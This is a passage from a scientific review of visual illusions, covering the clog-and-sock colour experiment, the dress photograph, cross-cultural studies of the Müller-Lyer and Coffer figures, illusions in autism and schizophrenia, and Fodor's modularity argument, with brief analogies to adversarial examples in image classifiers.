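3. Add an object that is usually white, the sock, which takes on the color of the light.

For example, suppose a clog reflects 0.8 of the red light, 0.4 of the green and 0.5 of the blue, under light with intensities of 50, 100 and 80 in those colors. The camera then receives 40, 40 and 40 from the clog, which is gray. A white sock that reflects 0.8 of each color sends 40, 80 and 64, which is greenish. A viewer who is sure the sock is white can infer that the light is green and see a pink clog, while a viewer who accepts a green sock sees a gray one.

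The researchers put seven pictures online and analyzed answers from 5,762 people. In ordinary light, about 98% named the right color for both the pink and the mint-green clogs. People disagreed about all five pictures taken in colored light, and poor screens and careless answers cannot explain much of that disagreement, because they would have affected the ordinary-light pictures too. In one colored-light picture of the pink clogs, 63% saw gray and only 18% saw pink. In another, more than 10% of people chose each of pink, green, gray and beige.

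In that four-way picture, people who saw the socks as white were over 12 times as likely to see pink clogs as people who did not. This result has the same weakness as the survey answers about shadow, because white socks and pink clogs are two parts of one interpretation. The link to experience was again much weaker. People who wore such socks were somewhat more likely to see them as white, but the researchers conceded that the effect was too small for them to claim a good understanding of where the assumption comes from.

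Almost 90% of people who saw pink clogs in the four-way picture also saw pink in an ambiguous photograph of a sneaker, compared with just over 10% of those who saw green clogs. But how people saw the clogs predicted little or nothing about how they saw the dress. A general tendency to correct for colored light would have affected how they saw both the sneaker and the dress, so people seem to rely on more specific assumptions, perhaps about white socks and laces for the shoes and about daylight for the dress.

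The experiment's best evidence is that the recipe worked every time, although the researchers digitally touched up some of the pictures. They had not yet tested the same clogs with socks that look white in any light, which should prevent viewers from using the socks to work out the lighting.

### An error that only some viewers make

*The dress and individual differences in the perception of surface properties* reports that everyone sees the real garment as blue and black in neutral light. By that standard, more than half of the people in each of Wallisch's surveys misjudged the dress's colors in an unedited photograph of an everyday object. This makes the dress one of the closest human counterparts to a natural adversarial example. The clogs are closer to a designed attack, in which the attacker changes the lighting instead of the pixels.

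The dress misleads only some viewers, so it resembles a photograph that one network misclassifies and another gets right. The picture may also lack the information needed to avoid the error. Gegenfurtner and colleagues attribute this to the camera's automatic white balance, which did not match the light in the shop. Toscani and colleagues cite measurements showing that the real dress is much darker than it is in the photograph, and that its lace is black, not brownish as in the photograph. People who see blue and black are right about the dress, but that doesn't show that they have the better visual system, because their assumption about the lighting may just have suited this shop.

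The split also bears on the argument that illusions are a side effect of accurate priors. If two people live under much the same light but have very different priors about it, at least one of those priors is inaccurate. Differences in daily routine could justify different priors, but the effect of early rising looks too small to explain so wide a split. Alternatively, viewers may have similar priors, and the two scenes may be about equally probable. Even an ideal observer would then be wrong about half the time, and chance could decide which color a person sees first and keeps seeing.

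Photographs that divide viewers over color seem to be rare. Wallisch and Karlovich note that people take over a trillion photographs a year and that only a handful are known to have this effect. But people noticed the dress because they disagreed about it. A photograph that made everyone see the same wrong color wouldn't start an argument, so we can't infer much from this count about how many photographs mislead all viewers in the same way.

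## Differences between cultures and between individuals

The people who disagreed about the dress mostly lived under similar light, so they are a poor test of whether surroundings shape vision. Since the end of the nineteenth century, researchers have run a stronger test by showing illusions to people who grew up in very different places. If an illusion results from an assumption that people learn from their surroundings, it should be weak in people who grew up where that assumption isn't learned.

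### From the Torres Strait to Evanston

In 1898 the British physician and psychologist W. H. R. Rivers took the Müller-Lyer figure to Murray Island, in the Torres Strait north of Australia. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes his apparatus, which worked like a box with a sliding lid. The two finned lines met end to end, and each participant moved the slide ten times until the lines looked equal. Every islander he tested showed the illusion, but less strongly than English adults did. Rivers thought the islanders might be focusing on the task differently.

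Rivers later tested three groups in India with a better instrument. The Todas, who kept livestock, experienced a weaker Müller-Lyer illusion than the English. The Uralis and Sholagas, who lived in thatched huts in the jungle, experienced the strongest illusion of anyone he tested. Later summaries sometimes omit this result. For example, *Cross‐cultural differences in object recognition* reports that Rivers found people from India and the Torres Strait less susceptible than the English to the Müller-Lyer illusion but more susceptible to the horizontal–vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than an equal horizontal one.

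The best-known study is by Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits, who published it in full in 1966. Over six years, their field workers tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, 13 of them in Africa, two in Evanston, Illinois, and one in the Philippines. Participants judged which line was longer in 12 Müller-Lyer drawings, where the true difference in length varied. A person's score was the number of answers that agreed with the illusion. Groups classed as European scored higher than the others, and the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, were almost unaffected by the illusion.

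Segall and colleagues explained this with the carpentered-world hypothesis, which needs every link in a causal chain to hold:

1. Right-angled corners are much more common in some people's surroundings than in others'.
2. These corners cast images on the eye that look like lines with fins.
3. During childhood, the visual system learns to treat such fins as cues to distance.
4. It applies the cue to the drawing and misjudges the lines.
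5. People who grow up with few such corners don't learn the cue, so the lines look equal or nearly equal to them.

In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues made the illusion a leading example in their argument that psychology relies too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They called it a kind of "culturally evolved by-product". This claim is bolder than saying carpentry strengthens the illusion, because it implies that most people in history would not have seen it at all.

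### The case against a learned cultural cue

Amir and Firestone think the bolder claim is almost certainly false. They give five lines of evidence, which break the chain in different places.

The natural scenes that Howe and Purves measured match the Müller-Lyer illusion, and adding scenes with buildings did not make the match stronger. This is evidence against the idea that people learn the illusion from the corners of buildings. People could still learn it from what they see, but nearly everyone would have the necessary experience.

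The illusion also occurs without anything that looks like a corner, such as with semicircles in place of fins, with three clusters of dots and no lines, and with the faces that Bunce and colleagues used. It even works by touch. In 1992 Suzuki and Arashida asked blindfolded people to trace raised ridges on braille paper and say which central ridge felt longer. One ridge had to be 30% longer than the other for the two to feel equal, compared with 28% for the visual version. A corner of a room doesn't feel like an arrowhead to a fingertip, so a learned link between corners and their flat images cannot explain the touch version.

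Animals provide evidence about whether the illusion requires human culture. In one experiment, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal, they chose the one with outward fins. Pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons also behave as if they see the illusion, although a study of British pet dogs did not find it. The Coffer preprint discussed below, *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, raises a difficulty, since laboratory animals live in cages and aquariums full of right angles. This matters less for the guppies, which grew up among gravel and plants in a tank with transparent walls. From inside, they could see only inward corners, yet both kinds of fin affected their choices when compared with a line without fins.

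The strongest evidence comes from children who had just gained useful sight. In 2015 Tapan Gandhi and colleagues reported on nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had dense cataracts in both eyes, apparently from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and the children wore a patch for 48 hours. Shortly after the patch came off, they compared the lines in several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. All nine gave the answer expected from the illusion on every version, and they were also susceptible to the Ponzo illusion. If each child had made a single guess, the chance of all nine giving the expected answer would be 1 in 512.

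Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude and the children might have had some sight earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that the parents had noticed poor vision within the first months, and that the children could hardly have learned about corners from a faint sensitivity to light and movement. Nine children are enough to show that the illusion doesn't require ordinary visual experience. But the children only chose which line looked longer, so the study cannot show whether experience changes the illusion's size. Gregory had earlier studied a man who regained his sight after about fifty years and found the illusions largely absent. That single case now looks like weak evidence that the illusions are learned, since decades of blindness may have affected his vision in other ways.

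Age differences also count against the hypothesis. If people learn the cue during childhood, the Müller-Lyer illusion should get stronger with age, but it is stronger in children than in adults.

### What the field data show

Amir and Firestone also returned to the original field reports. Segall's team had no systematic measure of carpentry. One person at each site filled in a questionnaire about landscape, houses and objects, and these descriptions fit the illusion scores badly:

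| Group | People | Buildings | Müller-Lyer illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| San, southern Africa | 46 | Simple curved windbreaks | Among the three weakest |
| Bété, Ivory Coast | 95 | Rectangular houses, doors and windows | Among the three weakest |
| Mine laborers, near Johannesburg | 72 | Mixed backgrounds, some with rectangular houses | Among the three weakest |
| Ijaw, Niger Delta | 162 | Nearly perfectly rectangular houses | Below average |
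| Zulu, South Africa | 100 | Mostly round houses, up to 25% roughly rectangular | Slightly above average |
| University students, Evanston | 30 | Modern city | Strong |

Only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round dwellings. The carpentered-world hypothesis predicts a weak illusion in both groups, but the illusion was weak only among the San.

The scoring also makes the group averages hard to trust. The researchers discarded people whose answers seemed confused, including anyone who chose the line with outward fins in all 12 drawings, but a person with a very strong illusion would answer the same way. Suppose half of a group scores 12 and the other half averages 6. The group's true average is 9, but it falls to 6 if the researchers discard everyone who scored 12. In some groups they discarded more than half of the participants. Segall and colleagues acknowledged that including everyone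 would have moved the Zulu closer to the Western groups.

They also reported that field workers who relied on interpreters weren't always sure what participants had been told, and that one admitted an impulse to make people reconsider unexpected answers. Amir and Firestone argue that such errors would leave a reliable illusion in the Western groups, where language was not a barrier, and scattered results elsewhere. Their explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the pattern, and it doesn't rule out a modest real difference between cultures.

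Other field studies have had mixed results. Comparisons in Zambia and Ghana supported the carpentered-world hypothesis, but in South Africa rural Xhosa people saw a stronger illusion than urban ones. Amir and Firestone applied modern statistics to Rivers's published averages and found that only 5 of 15 comparisons between groups were significant, and most of those 5 involved two versions of his apparatus. One of the more reliable differences was that the Uralis and Sholagas saw a stronger illusion than the Todas, which carpentry does not explain.

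More recent work with children suggests that context misleads rural people somewhat less. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* used two Ebbinghaus figures, a Müller-Lyer figure and the Sander figure, in which two equal diagonals look unequal. The children adjusted a red element, first without the misleading surroundings and then with them. The average error was 20.1% among urban German children, 17.7% among urban Japanese children and 13.9% among children in rural Cameroon. The differences between the groups did not vary reliably from figure to figure. These results fit the weaker claim that upbringing changes the size of an illusion, but the rural children clearly still saw the illusions.

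Press coverage has since revived the dispute without adding evidence. *Scientists Are Disputing This 'WEIRD' Optical Illusion Theory From The '60s* (Nash, 2026), published in October, relies on Amir and Firestone's review. *育った環境で「見える世界」が違う* (川勝, 2026), a Japanese article about the Namibian research described next, is dated October, but its text is from June 2025.

### The Himba and the Coffer figure

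The best current evidence for large cultural differences comes from the Himba, a traditionally semi-nomadic people of northern Namibia, and concerns figures other than the Müller-Lyer.

Most city dwellers see the Coffer figure as a grid of rectangular door panels, but the same lines also form rows of circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants from the US and UK saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. According to blue News (2025), 81% of the US and UK participants saw only rectangles and none saw only circles, while 48% of the villagers saw only circles and fewer than 2% saw only rectangles. About half of the villagers therefore saw both shapes, compared with about a fifth of the US and UK participants.

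The same research group tested other figures on people from the US, the UK, and a town and rural villages in Namibia. The journalist Nala Rogers counts six illusions in all in *Culture literally changes how we see the world* (2025). *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, by Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, reports deep differences even in amodal completion, seeing a partly hidden shape continue behind whatever covers it. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to US and UK participants, and that the reverse also happened. The figures included the café wall and the curvature blindness illusion, in which some identical wavy lines look like zigzags. The café wall result is especially surprising because Gregory attributed that illusion to early signals at contrast edges. Either experience affects early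 vision more than he supposed, or the participants understood the question about the lines differently.

Earlier work with the Himba concentrated on the Ebbinghaus illusion. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment* tested 336 people in Britain and Namibia. British children saw a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8, while children in traditional Himba villages saw none until they were 9 or 10. The illusion stayed weaker in villagers into adulthood, and it was stronger in children from the nearest town than in village children. Unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, the Ebbinghaus illusion emerges during childhood and at different ages in different places, so experience could play a larger role in it.

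That experience could be brief. *Exposure to an urban environment alters the local bias* (2012) measured local bias, the tendency to respond to the parts of a figure more than to the whole. The bias was smaller in Himba villagers who had visited a town than in those who had not, and smaller still in Himba who had moved there. But the villagers were not assigned to visit the town, and Amir and Firestone note that they went for health and other reasons. They also note that the number of visits did not predict the strength of the Ebbinghaus illusion. If town life retrained vision gradually, people with more visits should have had a stronger illusion.

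In lightness experiments, Himba villagers showed a weaker White's effect but a stronger contrast effect than urban Himba and Westerners. Both differences might come from a local bias, meaning that the villagers compared each gray patch mainly with its immediate surroundings.

### Seeing, attention and habits of answering

People can give different answers on illusion tasks because they see the figure differently, attend to different parts of it, or interpret the question differently. Most of these tasks do not separate the three causes.

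The Coffer figure, like the Necker cube, has two correct readings, so there is no error to measure and no point of subjective equality. Researchers can test which reading a viewer sees first and whether the other follows. The difference between groups seems to be more than a habit of answering, since four in five US and UK viewers reported no circles at all. Vocabulary is also an unlikely explanation. Amir and Firestone point out that most Himba in a 2024 study by Kroupin's group used words for shapes such as rectangles, although some researchers had written that the Himba lack words for geometric shapes. Amir and Firestone suggest that people may read such a figure differently because of differences in attention.

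Attention could also weaken the Ebbinghaus illusion, because concentrating on the central disc reduces interference from the ring. This is close to what Rivers suspected on Murray Island. Answering habits are a greater concern when people have to copy or describe a pattern. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* warns that people who ignore details in such tasks may be able to see them well but have no reason to think they matter.

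Experience with pictures may matter as much as experience with buildings. In *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*, Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014) showed participants photographs reduced to pure black and white. US adults readily recognized such an image after a cue, but the Pirahã, Amazonian hunter-gatherers who see few pictures, often did not. Himba villagers and Londoners probably differ in schooling and exposure to printed graphics as well as in the shape of their houses, so the Coffer result does not establish that architecture is the cause.

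Differences between industrialized societies look much smaller. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports that Michael Frank's team compared people in the US and China and found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion. Chinese participants did, however, say more about the background when describing pictures. *When stripes in clothes deceive* likewise found that horizontal stripes made a dress look thinner to people in both an Eastern and a Western culture. These results count against the idea that a generally more "holistic" East Asian style of perception strengthens illusions. We can infer little about the Himba from them, because the US–China comparison recruited its participants online and did not compare cities with remote villages.

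### Whether one person is prone to many illusions

People within one society also differ in how strongly they see an illusion. If a single trait, such as a general reliance on context, caused these differences, people easily misled by one illusion would be easily misled by others.

Lukasz Grzeczkowski and colleagues tested this in 2017 with six illusions. Of the 15 possible pairs, only the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions were significantly correlated. In 2019 Aline Cretenoud and colleagues found that 19 versions of the Ebbinghaus figure, differing in color, shape or texture, mostly correlated with each other, while different illusions hardly did. They concluded that most illusions have their own factor. The results of Jastrzębowska and colleagues fit this view. So does a finding, cited by Amir and Firestone, that people with a stronger visual Müller-Lyer illusion also had a stronger one by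 touch.

Unreliable measurements could hide a real correlation. The expected correlation between two sets of scores is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If two illusions truly correlate at 0.5 and both tests have a reliability of 0.85, the value Mazuz and colleagues found for the Ebbinghaus illusion, the observed correlation should be about 0.43. With reliabilities of 0.5, it would be only 0.25. In a study of 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a small study can miss a modest correlation.

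Makowski and colleagues did find a general factor in 250 people, but their participants made quick judgments, and the scores combined errors with response times. People who answer hastily tend to make more errors on every figure, which could create a general factor even if the percepts were unrelated. Tasks in which people adjust a figure until two parts look equal are less prone to this problem. The evidence therefore suggests that susceptibilities to different illusions are mostly separate, perhaps with a weak shared component.

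### Whether a deception would transfer between people

An attacker often builds a perturbation using one neural network and then tries it on another. Whether an illusion would transfer between people in the same way depends on the direction and size of the errors those people make.

Nearly everyone who sees the Müller-Lyer illusion errs in the same direction, so a figure designed with one person in mind should mislead most others. How many it misleads depends on how large an error the deceiver needs. Suppose the illusion averages 16.5%, as in the experiment by Bunce and colleagues, and varies between people with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If the comparison gap is 5% wider than the standard, about 97% of people will still judge it narrower. If it is 15% wider, only about 60% will.

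If people's susceptibilities to different illusions are separate, someone trying to deceive them would benefit from using several illusions. If 10% of people resist each of three unrelated illusions, only 0.1% resist all three. If a single trait governed all three, the same 10% might resist every one. Separate susceptibilities would also make testing people with one illusion a poor way to select those who are hard to deceive with another.

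The Coffer figure would transfer well between people in the same group but badly between groups. Four in five of the US and UK viewers would miss a circle hidden in its lines, but fewer than 2% of the Himba villagers would.

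## Whether autistic people and people with schizophrenia see weaker illusions

If an illusion comes from a prior, an observer who has a weaker prior or trusts the senses more should be fooled less. Researchers have tested this mainly in autistic people and people with schizophrenia, comparing each group with matched controls. Autism is a developmental condition that affects communication and often the senses. Schizophrenia is a psychiatric illness whose symptoms include hallucinations and delusions.

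### Two theories of weaker illusions

Pellicano and Burr (2012), in *When the world becomes 'too real'*, proposed that autistic people have weakened priors, or "hypo-priors". A hypo-prior spreads probability over a wider range of possibilities, so it influences perception less. They suggested that autistic people therefore tend to perceive the world more accurately. Jon Brock replied the same year that more precise senses would have a similar effect, because an observer with precise measurements relies less on the prior.

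Weak central coherence is an older theory that does not involve priors. As *Pupillary Responses Obey Emmert's Law and Co-vary with Autistic Traits* describes it, autistic people focus on details and so miss the whole or, in later versions of the theory, disregard it. The theory predicts weaker illusions wherever the surroundings cause the misjudgment, as in the Ebbinghaus figure.

The weak-prior theory makes a firm prediction only for illusions that depend on a prior, as the hollow-face illusion probably does. But Manning, Morgan and colleagues point out in *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children* (2017) that the Ebbinghaus illusion may come from interactions between cells early in the visual system. If so, a normal Ebbinghaus illusion in autistic people would be evidence against weak central coherence but would reveal little about their priors.

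### What a weak prior would cost

Pellicano and Burr argued that weaker priors make autistic people's perception more accurate. Teufel, Subramaniam and Fletcher (2013) objected in *The role of priors in Bayesian models of perception* that weaker priors would make it less accurate, because a prior that matches the environment reduces the average error.

The earlier speed example, in which the true speeds and the noise both have a width of 4, shows how large the cost could be. If an observer gives the measurement a weight of w and zero a weight of 1 − w, the mean squared error is

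w² × 16 + (1 − w)² × 16.

The first term is the noise that gets through, and the second is the error from pulling estimates toward zero. The table compares five observers. The last has less noise, so the first 16 in the formula becomes 4 for that observer.

| Observer | Weight on the measurement | Average estimate when the true speed is 10 | Mean squared error over all speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prior (width 4) | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
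| Weak prior (width 8) | 0.8 | 8 | 10.9 |
| No prior | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Overly strong prior (width 2) | 0.2 | 2 | 10.9 |
| Accurate prior, noise of 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 3.2 |

The observer without a prior doesn't see the illusion but has twice the average error. The weak prior and the sharper senses weaken the illusion equally, but the weak prior raises the error by about a third, while the sharper senses cut it by 60%. Experimenters therefore can't tell from a weak illusion alone whether someone sees better or worse than other people. They also need to measure precision, for instance with the just noticeable difference.

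Weak priors impair perception much less when the sensory measurements are precise, so a person with weak priors might see normally in good light and have trouble mainly in fog or at dusk.

### Autistic people and size illusions

In 1996 Francesca Happé showed six illusions on cards to 25 autistic people aged 8 to 16 and asked simple questions, such as whether two circles were the same size. They gave the illusory answer for fewer figures than either of two comparison groups of 21. Only the Müller-Lyer figure misled most of them.

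Manning and colleagues recount that attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Danielle Ropar and Peter Mitchell asked 23 autistic people to adjust figures until two parts looked equal. The Ponzo and Ebbinghaus illusions were as strong as in the comparison groups, and the Müller-Lyer illusion was stronger. Only the horizontal–vertical illusion was weaker, and that difference disappeared when Ropar and Mitchell used questions like Happé's. Another research team found weaker illusions in 15 autistic adults, and a third found no difference in 17 autistic children.

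Two people who see the same thing can answer questions like Happé's differently. Suppose two children both see one disc as 10% larger than the other. One child says "different" at any visible difference, while the other says "same" unless the difference exceeds 15%. Only the first child would appear to see the illusion. Children may also repeat what they have learned. Many of the children Manning and colleagues tested said they knew the illusions from science books and television.

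Manning and colleagues therefore designed a task in which such habits don't help. In one version, a child saw a reference disc among small circles and two comparison discs among large circles, and chose the comparison disc closer in size to the reference. One comparison disc, the standard, was randomly either 5% smaller or 5% larger than the reference. The other was between 1% and 16% larger than the standard.

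For example, suppose the reference measures 100, the standard 105 and the other disc 113. A child who sees no illusion should choose the standard. If the surroundings make both comparison discs look 20 units smaller, they look like 85 and 93, and the child should choose the other disc. A rule such as "the disc among small circles is bigger" would not help the child choose, because both comparison discs have the same surroundings.

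On this task, the Ebbinghaus illusion, measured as the difference between the two arrangements of circles, averaged 43% in 29 autistic children and 56% in 33 non-autistic children. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 38 percentage points weaker in the autistic group to 10 points stronger.

When the children adjusted a Müller-Lyer figure instead, the illusion was larger in the autistic group (51% against 40%). The autistic children also set plain lines slightly too long, and the researchers suspect that the groups differed in how they decided that two lines matched. That is plausible, although only some of the children did both tasks.

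The most precise of these comparisons is by Mazuz, Hadad and Ganel (2025), in *Intact Susceptibility to Visual Illusions in Autistic Individuals*, who gave 41 autistic and 40 non-autistic people, nearly all of them adults, the same battery of size illusions that Mazuz had developed earlier. After excluding people whose answers did not fit a smooth curve, they found these averages:

| Illusion | Autistic group | Non-autistic group |
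|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | 46.3% | 43.1% |
| Ponzo | 39.4% | 35.6% |
| Height–width (taller rectangles look narrower) | 2.3% | 1.8% |

None of the differences was significant, and all three were in the opposite direction to the prediction. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, the 95% interval implied by these data rules out the illusion being more than about 3.5 percentage points weaker in the autistic group. The just noticeable differences were also similar, which is evidence against Brock's suggestion that autistic people have sharper senses, at least for size.

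Mazuz and colleagues concluded that autistic people form and use priors normally. That conclusion depends on whether size illusions come from priors, which is still disputed. Their results are stronger evidence against weak central coherence, because all three illusions depend on context.

A difference may appear when the image is less clear. In 2022 Nahal Binur and colleagues blurred the height–width figure. Autistic and non-autistic people saw equally strong illusions without blur, but blur strengthened the illusion only in the non-autistic group. In the speed example, someone with an accurate prior who failed to rely on it more when the noise rose from 1 to 4 would have an average error of 14.2 instead of 8.

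Other work also suggests that autistic people differ more in how they update or adjust priors than in whether they have them. *10 years of Bayesian theories of autism* (Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès, 2023) found that a slight majority of studies showed no group difference in the use of priors. Reduced influence in autistic participants was more common for priors learned during an experiment than for priors they already had. Many of the studies were too small to detect modest differences.

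Van der Hallen and colleagues (2015) examined weak central coherence by combining 56 articles with about 1,000 autistic participants in total, covering many tasks besides illusions. They found that autistic participants processed wholes more slowly, but found no deficit in processing wholes and no advantage in processing details.

Some exceptions remain. Dots usually look less numerous when thin lines join them in pairs, and *Autistic individuals show less grouping-induced bias in numerosity judgments* reports that this illusion is weaker in autistic people. Researchers could test whether such results reflect how people see or how they answer by using measures that need no answer. *Contextual Information Modulates Pupil Size in Autistic Children* used one such measure, recording whether children's pupils responded to pictures that only looked like the sun.

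### The hollow mask and schizophrenia

The best-known evidence that some people resist an illusion comes from studies of schizophrenia. In 2009 Danai Dima and colleagues showed photographs of normal and hollow faces to 13 patients and 16 controls in a brain scanner. *Of schizophrenic sight and hollow faces* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2009) quotes a New Scientist report that the controls mistook the hollow faces for normal ones 99% of the time, while all the patients could tell the two apart.

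Brian Keane and colleagues later tested 30 patients and 25 controls with real hollow objects, both faces and scenes. They varied the surface texture and let people judge depth either with both eyes or by moving their heads. The patients experienced fewer illusions in every condition, but still experienced some. Texture strengthened the illusion in both groups, so the patients were using the same visual information as the controls.

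These results are consistent with patients having a weaker prior for outward-bulging faces. Suppose an ordinary viewer's prior favors a normal face over a hollow one by 1,000 to 1, and the shading and depth cues in a mask favor a hollow face by 100 to 1. The posterior still favors a normal face by 10 to 1. If a patient's prior favors a normal face by only 10 to 1, the same cues produce a posterior that favors a hollow face by 10 to 1, and the patient sees the mask correctly.

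This weaker prior would not cause errors with a well-lit normal face, because the depth cues would favor the right answer anyway. But if odd lighting made a normal face's shading favor "hollow" by 20 to 1, the patient would see a hollow face, while an ordinary viewer would still see a normal one.

The studies do not show that a weak prior is the cause. Patients might tell the photographs apart by noticing unusual shading while still seeing a bulging face. Keane and colleagues thought patients might be less inclined to see objects in general, not only faces, as convex.

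### Other illusions, attention and medication

Grzeczkowski, Roinishvili and colleagues (2018) compared patients with schizophrenia and controls on several illusions in two experiments. In each experiment, the groups differed on only one illusion. A conference abstract that appears to describe the same project, *Perception of visual illusions is intact in schizophrenia* (2018), reports one significant difference across ten illusions, with 59 patients and 54 controls in total. Even with no real differences, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

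Several other contextual effects also look normal in schizophrenia. *Illusory size effects in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* found that a drawn hallway changed the perceived size of a circle about equally in patients and controls. *Perceptual integration of head and eye cues to gaze direction in schizophrenia* found that patients had a normal illusion in which turning a head changes where its eyes seem to look.

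Inattention can make people seem less susceptible to an illusion than they are. If an attentive person gives the illusory answer on 95% of trials, someone who sees the same thing but guesses on a fifth of trials will give it on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. Fitting a full response curve reduces the problem, because evenly split guesses flatten the curve without moving the point of subjective equality.

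This seems to have happened with the contrast–contrast illusion, in which a textured patch looks fainter against a high-contrast background. Early studies found that patients resisted it. But *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* summarizes a study of 132 patients by Deanna Barch and colleagues, in which the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for attention. Inattention cannot explain Dima's result so easily, because random guessing would have made patients right about half the time.

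Medication is harder to rule out, because most patients take antipsychotic drugs and controls do not. Grzeczkowski and colleagues found no relation between the type of medication and the size of the illusions. For the hollow mask, *A neural model of modified excitation/inhibition and feedback levels in schizophrenia* reports that resistance to the illusion is greater in patients with more hallucinations and delusions and decreases with treatment. The drugs are therefore unlikely to cause the resistance, but patients usually recover while taking them, so it is unclear whether the drugs or the recovery restores the illusion.

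The stage of illness could also explain some of the conflicting results. *The glare illusion in individuals with schizophrenia* notes that in several studies, susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varied with the stage of schizophrenia. A study that mixes newly ill and long-term patients could therefore find no average difference from controls even if both subgroups differed from them.

### Hallucinations and strong priors

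Someone who hears a voice in a silent room perceives something without sensory evidence, which suggests a prior that is too strong. In 2017 Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett tested this idea by teaching people to expect a sound. According to *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk*, participants saw a checkerboard paired with a faint tone and pressed a button to report whether they heard the tone, holding it down longer if they were more confident. The experimenters left out the tone more and more often over 12 blocks of 30 trials.

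All the participants sometimes confidently reported tones that were absent, but people with a history of hallucinations did this much more often. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports that this was true whether or not they had sought treatment, so illness or medication alone is unlikely to explain it. In a model of the participants' answers, the difference was explained by a greater weight on the prior.

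These answers are open to the same doubt as the answers about illusions. A person who says "yes" more readily will also report hearing more tones that were not played. The confidence ratings help, but people can also differ in how readily they express confidence. The mechanism is also uncertain. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* simulated a strong prior as slow learning from new evidence and found that this version did not meet its criteria for a promising explanation.

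*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* reviews evidence that hallucinations come from priors that are too strong and evidence that they come from priors that are too weak. Both could be true if priors are weak in early sensory areas and strong at the levels that process objects and meaning. The brain would then interpret unreliable early signals confidently but wrongly.

The illusion studies fit this proposal poorly. *A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia* found that patients tend to resist high-level illusions more than low-level ones, and the hollow-mask illusion seems to depend on high-level knowledge of objects. At the low level, *No evidence for abnormal priors in early vision in schizophrenia* (2019) found no sign of the expected weakness.

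Priors may instead differ by where they come from. People learn to expect faces to bulge outward over a lifetime, but participants learned to expect the tone within minutes. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* suggests that such differences may explain some of the conflicting findings about hallucinations.

Researchers could compare these explanations by giving the same people both the tone task and the hollow mask. If one general tendency to rely on priors affected both tasks, the people who hear the most tones that weren't played should also see the strongest hollow-face illusion. But patients with more hallucinations and delusions are less susceptible to the hollow-face illusion, which suggests the opposite.

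## What knowledge and practice do to an illusion

The patients who resisted the hollow mask did so without anyone explaining it to them. Most people are still misled by a figure even after they learn that it is misleading and check it with a ruler. Yet people who match the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines hundreds of times often make smaller and smaller errors, and some eventually make none. Knowledge and practice therefore seem to affect an illusion differently.

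### Fodor's argument from persistence

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the Müller-Lyer illusion to argue that vision works independently of what a person believes. By the 1980s, the equality of the lines was common knowledge. In a 1984 passage that Amir and Firestone quote, Fodor asked, "Why isn't perception penetrated by THAT piece of background theory?" The argument runs as follows:

1. A viewer who has measured the lines believes that they are equal.
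2. The lines still look unequal to that viewer.
3. If the process that produces the percept could use the belief, it would make the lines look equal.
4. The process therefore does not use the belief.
5. Other beliefs are no different, so vision in general works without them.

Fodor called such a process a module. A module is fast and automatic, and it uses only the current input and built-in information. That information can include assumptions about the world, such as those that produce the checker shadow illusion, so Fodor's view is compatible with Bayesian accounts of illusions.

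Fodor's larger aim was to defend observation in science. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, explain that if theories changed what scientists see, scientists with rival theories could not settle a dispute by looking at the same experiment. Shared errors are harmless for this purpose, because scientists who all see unequal lines can still agree on how the lines look. Paul Churchland, Fodor's main opponent, replied that observations are still biased when everyone shares the bias.

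Steps 3 and 5 are the weakest. Vision might use the belief but give it too little weight to change the percept, and one ineffective belief doesn't show that all beliefs are ineffective.

Zenon Pylyshyn defended the narrower thesis that beliefs cannot change the computation in "early vision", the stage that works out shapes and surfaces before a person recognizes objects. Beliefs can still direct attention before this stage and influence recognition and judgment after it. Many apparent counterexamples do not refute this version, but it is harder to test, because people report what they see only after all the stages have run.

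A person looking at the Müller-Lyer figure can see one line as longer while knowing that the two are equal. The person can act on that knowledge, much as a pilot can trust the instruments over a false sense of tilt. An ordinary image classifier produces only one answer, so it has no second answer that could correct an error.

### Six ways to mistake something else for a changed percept

Cognitive penetrability is the disputed ability of beliefs and desires to change what people see, beyond what they judge or attend to. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects, and argued that none of them provides compelling evidence. Unlike Pylyshyn, they applied this conclusion to the whole of vision, including conscious percepts. They traced the reports to six pitfalls:

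| Pitfall | Reported effect | Result of a further test |
|---|---|---|
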